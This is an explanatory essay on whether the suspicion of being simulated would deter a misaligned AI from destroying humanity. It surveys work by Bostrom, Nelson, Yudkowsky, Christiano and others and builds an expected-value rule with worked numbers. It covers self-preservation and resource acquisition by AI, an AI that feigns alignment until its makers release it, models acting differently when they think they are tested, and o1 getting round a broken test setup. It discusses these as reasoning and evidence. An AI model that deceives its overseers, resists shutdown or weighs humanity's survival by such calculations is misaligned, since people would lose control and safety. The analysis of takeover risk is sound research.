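# Would the belief that it is being simulated deter an AI from destroying humanity?

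## The question and the reasoning it rests on

Simulation deterrence is the idea that an AI with the power to destroy humanity might hold back because it suspects that its world is a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation may reward it for sparing people or punish it for killing them. The idea belongs partly to AI safety and partly to philosophy, and it draws on philosophical work about how an agent should reason when it cannot tell which of several situations it is in. Advocates think it might restrain an AI that nothing else restrains. Critics answer that the AI has no more reason to expect simulators who favour mercy than simulators who favour something else.

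Rolf Nelson, who wrote about the idea on a mailing list and a blog in 2007, gave an example that is still the simplest introduction to it. In the year 2040, someone accidentally releases an AI whose only goal is to perform a certain calculation out to 400 decimal places. The AI has absorbed the internet and invented self-replicating nanorobots, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware. People would die as a side effect, because they live on the material it needs.

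Nelson's AI is goal-directed, meaning that it chooses actions by how well they serve an objective. It is also misaligned, meaning that its objective differs from what its makers wanted. Nobody can overpower it, and appealing to its conscience would not work because it values only its calculation. But suppose it thinks that the Earth, the people on it and its own nanorobots might exist only inside a computer in some larger world, and that the computer's owners might want to see how it treats its makers. If it destroys humanity, the owners may switch it off before it reaches the last digit. If it spares humanity, which here means leaving people alive and free on Earth after it has gained the power to remove them, the owners may let it finish. The AI values the digits equally whether it calculates them inside a simulation or outside one, so it has something to lose in either case. The question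 is whether suspecting that it is in a simulation would be enough to stop it from destroying humanity.

Base reality is the world that is not a simulation. The simulators are whoever built and runs a simulated world and can act on those inside it.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

The mere possibility of being deceived leads few people to change their plans, and there is no obvious reason why it should lead a machine to change its plans. In his 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, however, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued from ordinary expectations about future technology that the simulation hypothesis deserves a substantial probability. His argument concerns ancestor simulations, which are complete simulations of a civilisation's history, or of variations on it, with minds inside them. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, summarises the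 core of the argument as the claim that if we believe there is a substantial chance that our civilisation will one day run many ancestor simulations, we should believe that we are probably in one now.

The step from "many simulations" to "probably in one" is a matter of counting. On an estimate that Greene calls conservative, one computer of a mature civilisation could run through the entire history of humankind a million times every second. If even a few civilisations used such machines for this purpose, simulated people would vastly outnumber the others, and someone who could not tell from the inside which kind of person they were would have to bet on the larger group. Anyone who wants to avoid that conclusion has to deny that the simulations get made. This leaves three alternatives:

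1. Almost all civilisations go extinct before they can build ancestor simulations.
2. Almost all civilisations that could build them have no interest in doing so, perhaps because they learn nothing from them or think them immoral.
3. We are probably living in an ancestor simulation.

Bostrom recommends dividing one's confidence among all three possibilities, since the argument does not show that the third is true. Greene notes that this division puts the chance that we live in a simulation at about one in three.

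Two assumptions carry the reasoning. One is that a mind can run on hardware other than a brain, provided that the hardware carries out a similar computation. An AI, which is software already, could hardly object to that. The other is what Bostrom calls the bland indifference principle, and it requires a definition. An agent's credence in a claim is the probability that the agent gives to it. Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, writes the principle as a formula:

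Cr(SIM | f = x) = x

Here SIM is the hypothesis "I am simulated" and f is the fraction of observers who are simulated. If an agent learned that nine in ten observers are simulated, and had no other evidence about whether it was, its credence in SIM should be 0.9.

SIM is an unusual kind of hypothesis. An agent could know every fact about how many simulations exist and where, and still not know whether it is inside one of them. Philosophers call a belief on such a matter self-locating. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, define self-locating beliefs as those that situate an agent at a location or a time; for the present purpose it is enough to say that they concern which of several indistinguishable situations or copies is one's own. Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, has a homely example. O'Leary spends the night locked in the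 trunk of his car and knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, with no memory at two of the first waking. When he wakes, he knows exactly what happens that night. He does not know which waking this is, and Elga argues that he should give each the same credence. (The villain of Elga's title faces the same puzzle about whether he is himself or a duplicate.)

Elga's principle requires equal credence only between situations that feel the same from the inside and belong to the same possible world, as O'Leary's two wakings do. It does not require equal credence between living an ordinary life and being in a quite different universe where that life is an illusion. Elga calls such a requirement absurd.

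Self-locating claims are also easily confused with ordinary claims that use nearly the same words. *Against Self-Location* (2024) separates two readings of "I am certain that I am not a simulation". The speaker may mean "I am one of the observers who are not simulated", which is self-locating, or "no simulation could have experiences like mine", which is a general claim about simulations that an outsider could assess equally well. An AI might reject the simulation hypothesis because it accepts the general claim, without ever considering the self-locating one.

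Nelson's AI could reason in the same way, but Bostrom's argument compares simulated people with unsimulated ones, whereas the AI would have to compare the number of AIs in its own position, about to take over a planet, inside and outside simulations. A civilisation could run a great many simulations of the Middle Ages without adding to the number of simulated AIs in that position.

### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

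Discussions of this subject often use "it might be a simulation" for any of three different beliefs.

An AI may believe that a laboratory is testing it in a staged environment, with invented files, invented users and perhaps an invented chance to seize power. The engineers running such a test live in the world that the AI's training data describe, and they have the ordinary powers to retrain it, shut it down or release it. Experiments on present models concern this belief. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) cites stress tests of 16 models in which Anthropic's model Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. This finding is only indirect evidence of what a model would do if it doubted that the whole universe was real.

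The AI may instead believe that its whole world, laboratory included, runs on the computers of a far more advanced civilisation. If this hypothesis, which is Bostrom's, is correct, most of the AI's beliefs about its surroundings are still true. Greene, following the philosopher David Chalmers, points out that "I have hands" would be true in such a world, though hands would consist of bits. The people on the simulated Earth would likewise exist, and the AI could kill or spare them. The AI would have been wrong about whether someone outside that world could stop or alter it. Greene therefore classes the hypothesis as a metaphysical one, about what reality consists of, rather than a sceptical one.

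The remaining belief is the fully sceptical one that the AI's sensory data are false and nothing like the Earth it perceives exists anywhere. The familiar human version is the brain in a vat. Elga thinks an agent may reasonably give such a hypothesis very little credence even when the evidence cannot rule it out, but that the agent can't presume against a self-locating doubt in the same way. The sceptical belief alone also gives the AI no reason to act in any particular way. For that, the AI would need a further view about who is feeding it the data and what they want.

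Nelson's plain-language introduction on his blog, among the posts headed *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), mixes all three. The AI wonders whether its camera feed is faked, whether its user is another AI posing as a human, and whether the Wikipedia articles it has downloaded are fantasies, with France and Mexico as fictitious as Mordor. The introduction also appeals to brains in vats and to Bostrom. The mixing matters little for Nelson's purpose, because he needs only an AI in doubt and somebody in control of the simulation who will reward it for being kind.

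An AI's belief that its makers are testing it depends on different evidence from a belief that its whole universe is simulated. A clumsy detail in a staged email is evidence of a test, but almost no evidence about whether the universe is simulated. An AI convinced that its makers have released it could still believe that it lives in a simulated universe. The AI's possible gains also differ, since whoever runs a simulated universe could offer it things that a testing team cannot.

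### The decision rule

The considerations so far fit into one inequality. The AI spares humanity if

s × G > k × K + r × c

where

- s is its credence that it lives under simulators who reward sparing humanity, and G is what it gains from them by sparing;
- k is its credence that it lives under simulators who penalise sparing, and K is what it loses to them by sparing;
- r is its credence that no one who cares is watching, and c is what sparing costs it in that case.

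The AI uses ordinary expected-value reasoning. For each kind of world, it compares how well its goal fares if it spares humanity and if it does not, and weights the difference by its credence in that kind of world. G therefore includes any punishment the AI escapes as well as any reward it collects. The third case, r, covers both base reality and simulations whose owners do not care what happens to people, so s, k and r add up to 1.

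The AI's own goal determines all the values. For Nelson's AI, a reward has value only if it makes the 400 digits more likely, and human deaths count only through their effect on the digits.

Bostrom's argument is not enough to determine s. If the AI accepts the argument and assigns a probability of one third to living in an ancestor simulation, it still has to divide that third among simulators who would reward it for sparing humanity, simulators who would penalise it for doing so, and simulators who do not care. The probability assigned to indifferent simulators counts towards r.

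Habdank's paper contains the published argument closest to the rule. It proposes giving AIs a constructed worldview, Simulation Theology, in which an optimiser in base reality runs our universe to use the data that human lives produce, and would end the run if humanity stopped producing them. Habdank concludes that a harmful plan is irrational for an AI whenever p × q × L exceeds the plan's expected gain, where p is the AI's credence in this worldview, q is the probability it assigns to the plan provoking an intervention or the end of the run, and L is the value it places on the run continuing. In the notation above, p × q corresponds to s, L to G, and the gain from the plan to the cost of sparing. Nothing corresponds to k or K, because the worldview stipulates that the simulators want humanity to flourish. An AI that works out for itself what simulators might want can't rely on that stipulation.

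### A worked example

Nelson's blog supplies usable numbers, for a different imaginary AI that maximises a reward signal. He sets the value of taking over without regard for people at 1. Taking over while leaving people reasonable autonomy is worth 0.999, so c is 0.001. Simulators who want humanity spared will let a merciful AI keep its 0.999 and cut a destructive one to 0, which makes G 0.999. If the AI ignores the possibility of simulators with the opposite taste, k is zero and the rule becomes

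0.999 × s > 0.001 × (1 − s)

which holds whenever s is above 0.001. This is Nelson's own threshold: a credence of just over one in a thousand is enough.

Suppose the AI also considers simulators who would cut it to 0 for sparing people and leave it with the full 1 for destroying them, so K is 1. The credences in this table are invented for illustration.

| Kind of world | Credence | Value if it spares | Value if it destroys | Effect of sparing |
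|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulators reward sparing | s = 0.01 | 0.999 | 0 | gains G = 0.999 |
| Simulators penalise sparing | k = 0.002 | 0 | 1 | loses K = 1 |
| No one who cares is watching | r = 0.988 | 0.999 | 1 | loses c = 0.001 |

The left side of the rule is 0.00999. The right side is 0.002 plus 0.000988, or about 0.003, so the AI spares humanity even though it is almost 99 per cent sure that nobody is watching. If k rises to 0.01, so that the AI considers the two kinds of interested simulator equally likely, the right side grows to 0.01098 and the AI destroys humanity. With these payoffs, the AI's decision changes when k reaches about 0.009, nine-tenths of s.

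How much the AI gives up by sparing humanity matters as much. If k is zero again and leaving the Earth alone halves what the AI can achieve, then c is 0.5 and a merciful AI ends up with 0.5 instead of 0.999. Sparing humanity is then the better choice only if s is above one half. With payoffs of this form, the required credence always equals c, which is why so much of the case for deterrence depends on c being small.

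Writers disagree about the size of every quantity in the rule. The size of c depends on how much the Earth could contribute to the AI's goal and how much the rest of the universe could contribute without it. Those who think a mere suspicion of being simulated would deter the AI hold that c is so small compared with a possible G that even a tiny s would be enough. In Nelson's scheme, people try to raise s by promising to simulate such an AI one day and reward it if it shows mercy.

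The dispute over whether the AI could find out that its world is real is about r, and so about how much credence is left for s and k together. Brian Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* objects that an agent's own information, not the general proportion of simulated minds, should guide its credence. How the remainder splits between s and k depends on what simulators would want. According to the symmetry objection, simulators who reward killing are, for all the AI knows, as likely as simulators who reward sparing. The second calculation above shows what follows if that is right and the stakes are about equal.

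G, K and c all depend on what the AI values. An AI that wants only 400 digits can be given all of them inside a simulation, while one that wants as much of something as possible may consider any reward there trivial compared with what it could get in base reality. An AI also might not apply such a rule at all. Nelson himself listed ways this could happen. For instance, the AI might destroy the world before the simulation hypothesis occurred to it, or its makers might have built in the axiom that its world is real.

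## Why a goal-directed AI would harm humanity, and what sparing it would cost

An AI would need to be deterred only if it had a reason to harm people. A goal-directed AI will harm humanity once it has the power to do so if the harm serves its objective on balance, after counting everything the AI would gain and lose. This is true almost by definition, since a goal-directed AI chooses whatever serves its objective best. The disagreement is about how often harming humanity would serve an AI's objective on balance.

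### From a harmless goal to a harmful plan

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can't rely on an AI clever enough to overpower humanity to also see that it shouldn't. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and his orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of it can be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some minor exceptions. For instance, a very stupid system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

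His thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be superb at planning, and the thesis concerns only planning. It is also only about what is possible, not how likely developers are to end up with an AI with such a goal.

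An AI whose goal is to count sand would be dangerous because of what it would do to get the counting done. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so being switched off is a very bad outcome by its own values, and it will try to prevent it. Space, time, energy and matter would all help it play more chess, so it will try to acquire them, and it has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in doing so. Omohundro expects it to break into other machines and copy itself. The robot needs neither fear nor ambition to do any of this. In the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008) adds the condition that the prediction holds "without special precautions".

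Bostrom's version of the idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One such aim is survival. Another is keeping its goals unchanged, because an agent whose goals are altered will stop working towards its current ones. Both aims would set an AI against makers who want to shut it down or retrain it. Removing rivals is another such aim. Nate Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that if humanity has just produced one superintelligence, it could produce another, and the first would have reason to prevent this.

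Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the point about resources into mathematics. They divide the universe into n regions. The agent's utility U is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

At each step the agent distributes its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it has put there. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is constant, meaning that it prefers no state of that region to any other. The paper defines a "cheap lunch" in such a region as a series of actions that produces new resources without using any up, though it may tie some up for a while. The paper's example is building solar panels. Suppose humans live in a region the agent is indifferent to, and a plan leaves that region alone. The first lemma shows that adding a cheap lunch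 there is feasible and at least as good for the agent, provided the lunch needs only resources the plan is not using elsewhere. The larger plan is strictly better if the new resources make a better action possible in another region. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the humans alone only if its utility function gives it one.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. The theorems are useful because they make the assumptions explicit. They assume that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, that the values of the regions add up, and that the agent knows what its actions will yield.

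### What the conditional leaves open

Someone can accept all of this and still doubt that anyone will build such an AI, because training might produce systems with no stable objective, or developers might stop in time. Some objectives, such as helping people flourish, also wouldn't require destroying humanity. *AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, makes the modest claim that an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to achieve any kind of goal, and that some of those goals might require destroying humanity.

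The argument that a goal-directed AI would harm humanity does not apply to an AI with firm prohibitions, because such an AI does not choose actions only by how well they serve an objective. If it never considers plans that involve killing people, it does not weigh what it would gain by killing them.

Omohundro's example of a ban on self-improvement gives a reason to distrust prohibitions that developers add to a system whose goal conflicts with them. If the developers block the system's access to its own code, it will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion against changing itself, it may build other agents to do the computing it cannot. In both cases the ban is narrower than the conduct the developers want to prevent, and the system has a motive to look for the gap. A prohibition on causing deaths by any route would not fail in this way if the system had no motive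 to weaken it. Whether anyone can build such a prohibition is a separate question, and in staged tests some current models have harmed people to reach a goal despite being trained not to.

### Trade, avoidance and slight kindness

Several critics accept that a powerful AI would want resources but deny that it would harm people to get them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Waser and Hall as arguing that cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal, and Tipler as arguing that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Relations between species suggest a similar argument. Humans protect bees because bees pollinate crops, and swimmers who meet jellyfish generally find it easier to go elsewhere than to exterminate them. Greater power makes extermination easier, but it also makes avoidance and cooperation easier, so an AI's power alone does not show which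 it will choose.

The argument from trade holds only if trading with humans remains better for an AI than taking what they have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligent AI, addresses the argument in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He gives an example of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, each country gets the same meal for less labour, 25 hours for Freedonia and 45 for Sylvania. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist, and it does not show that Sylvania's people produce more from their land than Freedonia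 could produce by taking it. Similarly, horses could still work after the car arrived, but their labour was not always worth the cost of their hay.

Avoidance has a similar weakness, because an indifferent neighbour can be deadly. People have destroyed many rainforest species without wishing them harm, simply because they wanted the land.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a better objection in a comment on Soares's post. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, and argues that even a tiny preference for or against people will outweigh so small a gain. He puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than this on things like preserving the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He sees no good reason to be confident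 that an AI would care less than that about the civilisation that created it.

Soares replied that his post concerns only an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He thinks that making an AI care even a little, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. He also doubts that slight caring would save anyone. Humans who try to preserve nature might end up redesigning it to remove the suffering of wild animals, and an AI slightly fond of something like humanity might likewise replace people with a version it preferred.

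They disagree, then, about how likely an AI is to have some motive to spare people. Greenblatt (2025) sets out the common ground in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If AIs held effectively all power, did not care about keeping people alive and had no external incentive to do so, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. He still puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at only about 25 per cent, largely because he thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He says these percentages are guesses. He lists simulations among the possible external incentives, but adds that it is unclear how that incentive would work out.

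### What simulation deterrence disputes

Simulation deterrence is a claim about that kind of external incentive. Its advocates accept that an AI would harm humanity if doing so served its objective, but they deny that it would serve the objective once the AI has taken simulators into account. Nelson's AI would spare people without coming to value them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a simulator who rewarded the agent for sparing humans would not change its utility function. The agent would simply get more resources by doing nothing in the human region than by building solar panels there.

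Arguments that such an AI would be ruthless therefore don't count against deterrence, and may even support it. The chess robot resists anyone who tries to switch it off, and for the same reason it would take seriously a simulator who could switch it off from outside its world. An AI that hated people would be harder to deter, because it might accept a loss to harm them. To show that deterrence fails for a calculating AI, a critic has to show that the AI would still gain by harming humanity after accounting for the simulators' possible responses. That depends partly on how much the AI gives up by sparing humanity, which is c in the decision rule.

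### A hole in the shell around the Sun

The best-known figure for what an AI would lose by sparing humanity comes from Yudkowsky's essay. He disputes the argument that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines an AI that builds a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures all of its light, and asks how much of that light the AI would lose by leaving a hole for the sunlight that reaches Earth.

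The share follows from simple geometry. At Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres,

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. The same share of $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77.18 merely because he is rich. Nor could humanity expect to buy the sunlight. That would be like getting $77 from Arnault for an Oreo cookie, which he can buy more cheaply elsewhere.

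Yudkowsky accepts that sparing humanity would take little of an AI's resources, but argues that this is no reason for the AI to do it if it doesn't want to. Even if Arnault gave his money away at random in lots of $77, he could make fewer than three billion gifts, and there are far more things than that he could pay for. By the same reasoning, an AI that did want people alive would not need a large solar system to sustain them. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

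Yudkowsky expects an AI to want all the sunlight partly because companies will not stop at an unambitious one. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and left everyone alone, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. He also sees persistence as part of what makes an AI good at hard problems. In a security test, OpenAI's model o1 was asked to break into a piece of software that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found another flaw in the setup, started the software itself, and got the answer from it. Yudkowsky's more technical argument is that an AI that accepts any "good enough" plan might accept a plan to build a successor that is never satisfied. This weakens the hope that modest goals stay modest, but it doesn't show that such an AI would actually build the successor.

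The essay's conclusion depends on its stated condition that the superintelligences "don't care about you". Yudkowsky finds that humanity has nothing to pay them with, but he does not consider payment by somebody else. Arnault would have a reason to part with $77, whether or not he liked the recipient, if he thought a third party might otherwise confiscate his fortune.

### The cost of delay

The sunlight figure is a share of a single star's output. An AI that expected to spread across the universe would lose very little by leaving a gap in one Dyson shell, but it might care a good deal about a delay in setting out. David Matolcsi, who proposes that a successful future civilisation should simulate such AIs and reward those that spare humanity, thinks delay may be the AI's main loss. The fastest way to launch probes might be to turn the whole of Earth into a first industrial base, which would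 probably make the planet uninhabitable. Christiano likewise thinks that the by-products of rapid industrialisation threaten people far more than a Dyson shell does.

Matolcsi estimates the loss from delay using a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord. Because the universe is expanding, about three galaxies a year move beyond the reach of anything setting out from Earth, which is roughly one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. If alien civilisations are also expanding, the AI loses more by starting late, because they will occupy space it could have had. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest of them are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would have taken Earth already, and he concludes that a year's delay reduces what the AI can obtain by at most one part in 100 million. He appears to compare distances rather than volumes. If aliens lay at that distance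 in every direction, the loss by volume would be about three times as large, which is still very small.

Keeping Earth livable may delay the AI by less than a year. Christiano guesses about a month, and Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. At Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose the AI one part in 60 billion. The AI could also put its industrial base on Mars, as Matolcsi suggests, and it might need the time anyway to make sure it could keep control of its probes. Burning the biosphere for fuel would save little time. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure recently, that a square metre of it holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area.

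The estimates also depend on what counts as survival. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning digital copies of their minds, might take about a trillionth. An AI with a very weak motive to spare people might keep them only as uploads, or boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, and neither would leave them alive and free on Earth.

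One reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that such fractions are misleading. A billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy, and a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling one per cent of her pantry with apples. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up that billionth, however large it is in absolute terms. The two did not agree on whether an AI would naturally care in that way. The objection has less force against deterrence, because simulators could reward the AI with more of whatever it already values, just as the shopper would take an apple if someone gave her two peaches for doing so.

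### Rivals, and when mercy becomes expensive

People left alive and free could build a second superintelligence. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to take humanity apart than to run a monitoring system that clever people would keep trying to defeat. This risk doesn't depend on how much sunlight or matter Earth has, so the size of the universe doesn't remove it. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with people's bodies. This seems right if the AI can already run a civilisation across many stars. A newly dominant AI with few machines and many enemies is in a weaker position, and Christiano says that a weak AI might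 find it hard to make itself safe without killing people.

The tiny estimates of c apply to a patient AI that has already won. Competition between AIs could make c much larger. A delay of a few days would barely change the total resources the AIs eventually control, but Christiano points out that it could decide which of them gets a large share. He considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Greenblatt adds that c could also be larger for an impatient AI, one that values the near future so much more than the distant future that waiting a month would lose it more than a millionth of everything it cares about. Many people might also die during the takeover itself, before the AI could spare anyone.

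For such an AI, c could be one part in 100 million, Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay. In Nelson's example, c and the credence needed were both about one in a thousand. With similar payoffs and the lower c, the AI needs a credence of only about one in 100 million in simulators who reward sparing humanity, provided it gives no credence to simulators who penalise sparing. But a lower c does not offset simulators who penalise sparing. If the AI gives them a credence of one in a million, with as much at stake, its credence in simulators who reward sparing must also exceed one in a million. What the AI loses by leaving Earth alone raises that threshold by only one per cent.

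## The case that a mere suspicion of being tested would be enough

If a one in 100 million credence that it is in a simulation could make an AI spare humanity, perhaps the AI would reach that credence on its own. Several writers argue that a very intelligent AI would suspect that someone is testing it in a simulation, and that the suspicion alone would stop it from destroying humanity. If they are right, people would not have to promise it a reward or trick it into doubting its surroundings.

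### Anthropic capture

Bostrom named the idea "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It occurs when an AI thinks it may be in a simulation and therefore tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. ("Anthropic" refers here to reasoning about one's place among observers, not to the company.) Bostrom counts anthropic capture as a form of capability control, which limits what an AI does without changing its goals.

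He argues that a young AI, which has only just become powerful and uses a small part of one planet's resources, would take far less computing power to simulate than an AI that has spread across galaxies. A mature civilisation could therefore run a great many simulations of young AIs on a tiny share of its computers. If enough civilisations do so, a young AI should think it quite likely that it is in one of those simulations. This version of the simulation argument counts AIs that have yet to expand, which is much more relevant to deterrence than counting simulated people. It still depends on a guess about what mature civilisations choose to simulate.

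How the AI responds depends on its goal and on what it expects simulators to want. Bostrom considers an AI with a satiable goal, one that limited resources can fully or almost fully meet. If this AI believes that most simulations matching its observations will reward it for cooperating with its creators, but not for breaking out or acting against them, it might cooperate even if it could take over the world and would achieve more by doing so. Bostrom remarks that the possibility of a simulator, even if none exists, could restrain such an AI better than a thick steel door.

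Bostrom is cautious about how far to rely on this. The example assumes that the AI expects simulators to favour cooperation, and in his summary of control methods he describes anthropic capture as very important but dependent on esoteric considerations.

Habdank draws on an observation from forensic psychology that psychopathic people behave less antisocially if they believe that someone is always watching and that consequences are inevitable. He wants developers to instil a comparable belief in AI systems. An AI subject to anthropic capture would instead arrive at the belief by itself. That might make the belief more likely to last, since an AI that discovered its makers had planted a convenient belief would have a reason to discard it. But nobody would control what the AI concluded about its simulators' wishes.

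### Pretending for ever

In *The Reverse Basilisk*, a May 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Dunning K. imagines an AI that has just learned it is in a simulation, which humans built to test whether its goals match theirs. They don't match, so the AI pretends they do until the humans let it out. It then has to decide whether to stop pretending.

Once released, the AI has better evidence for the simulation hypothesis than any person, because it has already lived in a simulation. The people who released it might themselves be part of a simulation run by someone who wants to see how AI development tends to go. If so, and if the AI turns on them, whoever is watching can switch everything off. Later releases wouldn't settle the matter, since each new world could always be another simulation.

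Dunning K. suggests that the AI can compromise by pretending to be aligned forever, at least well enough to avoid being shut down, and pursuing its own goal as far as the pretence allows. An AI that wants to turn all the matter in the universe into cupcakes can settle for making some. It will make fewer at any one time but keep making them for much longer. Dunning K. also thinks that the AI's goal is unlikely to be the exact opposite of what its makers wanted, because the goal "must have come from somewhere".

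The compromise, however, requires the AI to pretend forever and leave humans in charge, giving up nearly all the matter it could have taken in base reality. If its goal is to make as many cupcakes as possible, c is close to 1, and under the decision rule it would have to be almost certain that it was still in a test to keep pretending. The prospect of a longer run doesn't change this, because an AI that had really taken over base reality would have nobody left to shut it down. The AI also has some evidence that the same humans aren't testing it again, because it saw through their last test.

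Merel argues in *How I Learned To Stop Worrying And Love The Shoggoth* that an AI loses nothing by behaving well. His "alignment wager" assumes that an AI cannot be certain whether it is in a simulation. If it is, behaving unethically leaves the simulator with less to learn and makes the AI less likely to appear in future simulations. If it is not, behaving ethically still gives it the most opportunities to learn and to form relationships of trust. Merel concludes that ethical behaviour is the better choice in both cases, even for an AI that cares only about paperclips.

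If the claim about base reality were true, c would be zero or negative, and the AI would have a reason to spare people without thinking about simulations. But that claim repeats the argument from trade and has the same weakness. The claim about simulations assumes that the simulators want to learn and that the AI wants to appear in more of their simulations. Merel concludes that the wager gives AIs a strong incentive to avoid overtly harmful actions but guarantees nothing.

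### A small credence against a smaller cost

A more careful argument accepts that the AI would give up something by sparing humanity, and relies on the loss being tiny. It appeared in 2024 in *Alignment by default*, a LessWrong post that grew out of a comment on Yudkowsky's essay about sunlight. The post accepts his figure of 4.5 parts in 10 billion for the loss, and asks whether the AI would not assign a much higher probability than that to being in a simulation, "being tested precisely for its willingness to spare its creators".

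In terms of the decision rule, the author sets c at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and treats G as close to 1, since an AI that fails the test loses everything. With k at zero, the AI spares humanity if

s > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The author guesses that the AI's actual credence would be "a few orders of magnitude" higher than this. If that means a factor of a thousand, s is 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the AI's expected gain from sparing people is about a thousand times its expected loss.

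That margin depends heavily on G, which the post does not discuss. What the AI would give up is measured as a share of what it could have in base reality, so the reward has to be measured on the same scale. If the AI values everything it could get in a simulation at only a thousandth of what base reality offers, G is 0.001 and the credence needed rises to 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, which eliminates the margin.

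The AI's suspicion of being tested also counts towards s only if it thinks the simulators would be content with mercy after a takeover. The testers in *The Reverse Basilisk* shut down an AI for deceiving its makers, and might do the same to one that seized the solar system but let sunlight through to Earth. If simulators demanded obedience as well as mercy, the AI would give up about as much by passing the test as by pretending for ever.

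The author does not claim that an AI is more likely to be simulated as a test of mercy than for all other reasons combined. A commenter replied that the AI then has no reason to think simulators prefer mercy to killing. This is the symmetry objection, and it makes k greater than zero. The author answered that nobody can tell which group of possibilities is larger, and that being "approximately completely unsure" is still much better news than the 99 per cent or higher chance of doom that the author attributes to Yudkowsky. Despite its title, the post therefore defends uncertainty about whether humanity would survive.

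### Other small risks

A loss of a few parts in 10 billion is so small that almost anything could exceed it. Another commenter on the post mentioned the familiar danger that people left alive would build a rival AI. The commenter also suggested that if the AI leaves people the resources they need, it may take longer to build its Dyson shell, and aliens or a nearby supernova might destroy the AI in the meantime.

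These risks all add to c. If sparing people raises the AI's chance of losing everything by one in a million, c is at least 10⁻⁶, more than 2,000 times the figure for sunlight, and s has to exceed 10⁻⁶ as well. The commenter allowed that the risks would matter little to an AI that could quickly take complete control of the solar system. The post's author thinks that enforcing a ban on building rivals would cost such an AI less than the lost sunlight. (People under that ban would be somewhat less than free.)

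The author drew the surprising conclusion that a more powerful AI might be more likely to spare humanity, and wondered whether trying to confine AIs was a mistake. The commenter thought this was the wrong lesson, because confinement might work. The commenter also warned against reasoning in the style of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify complying. If that seems absurd, a sensible AI might also refuse to base its treatment of a planet on a credence of one in a billion. But the AI can't settle the question by ignoring all small probabilities, because a loss of 4.5 parts in 10 billion is equally easy to ignore, and an AI that rounded both to zero would have no reason either to spare humanity or to destroy it.

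Some small risks give an AI a reason to spare humanity. One participant suggested that alien superintelligences might consider any AI that had exterminated its creators untrustworthy and kill it on sight. An AI worried about this would spare humanity for much the same reason as one that suspected it was in a simulation, even if it believed its world was entirely real.

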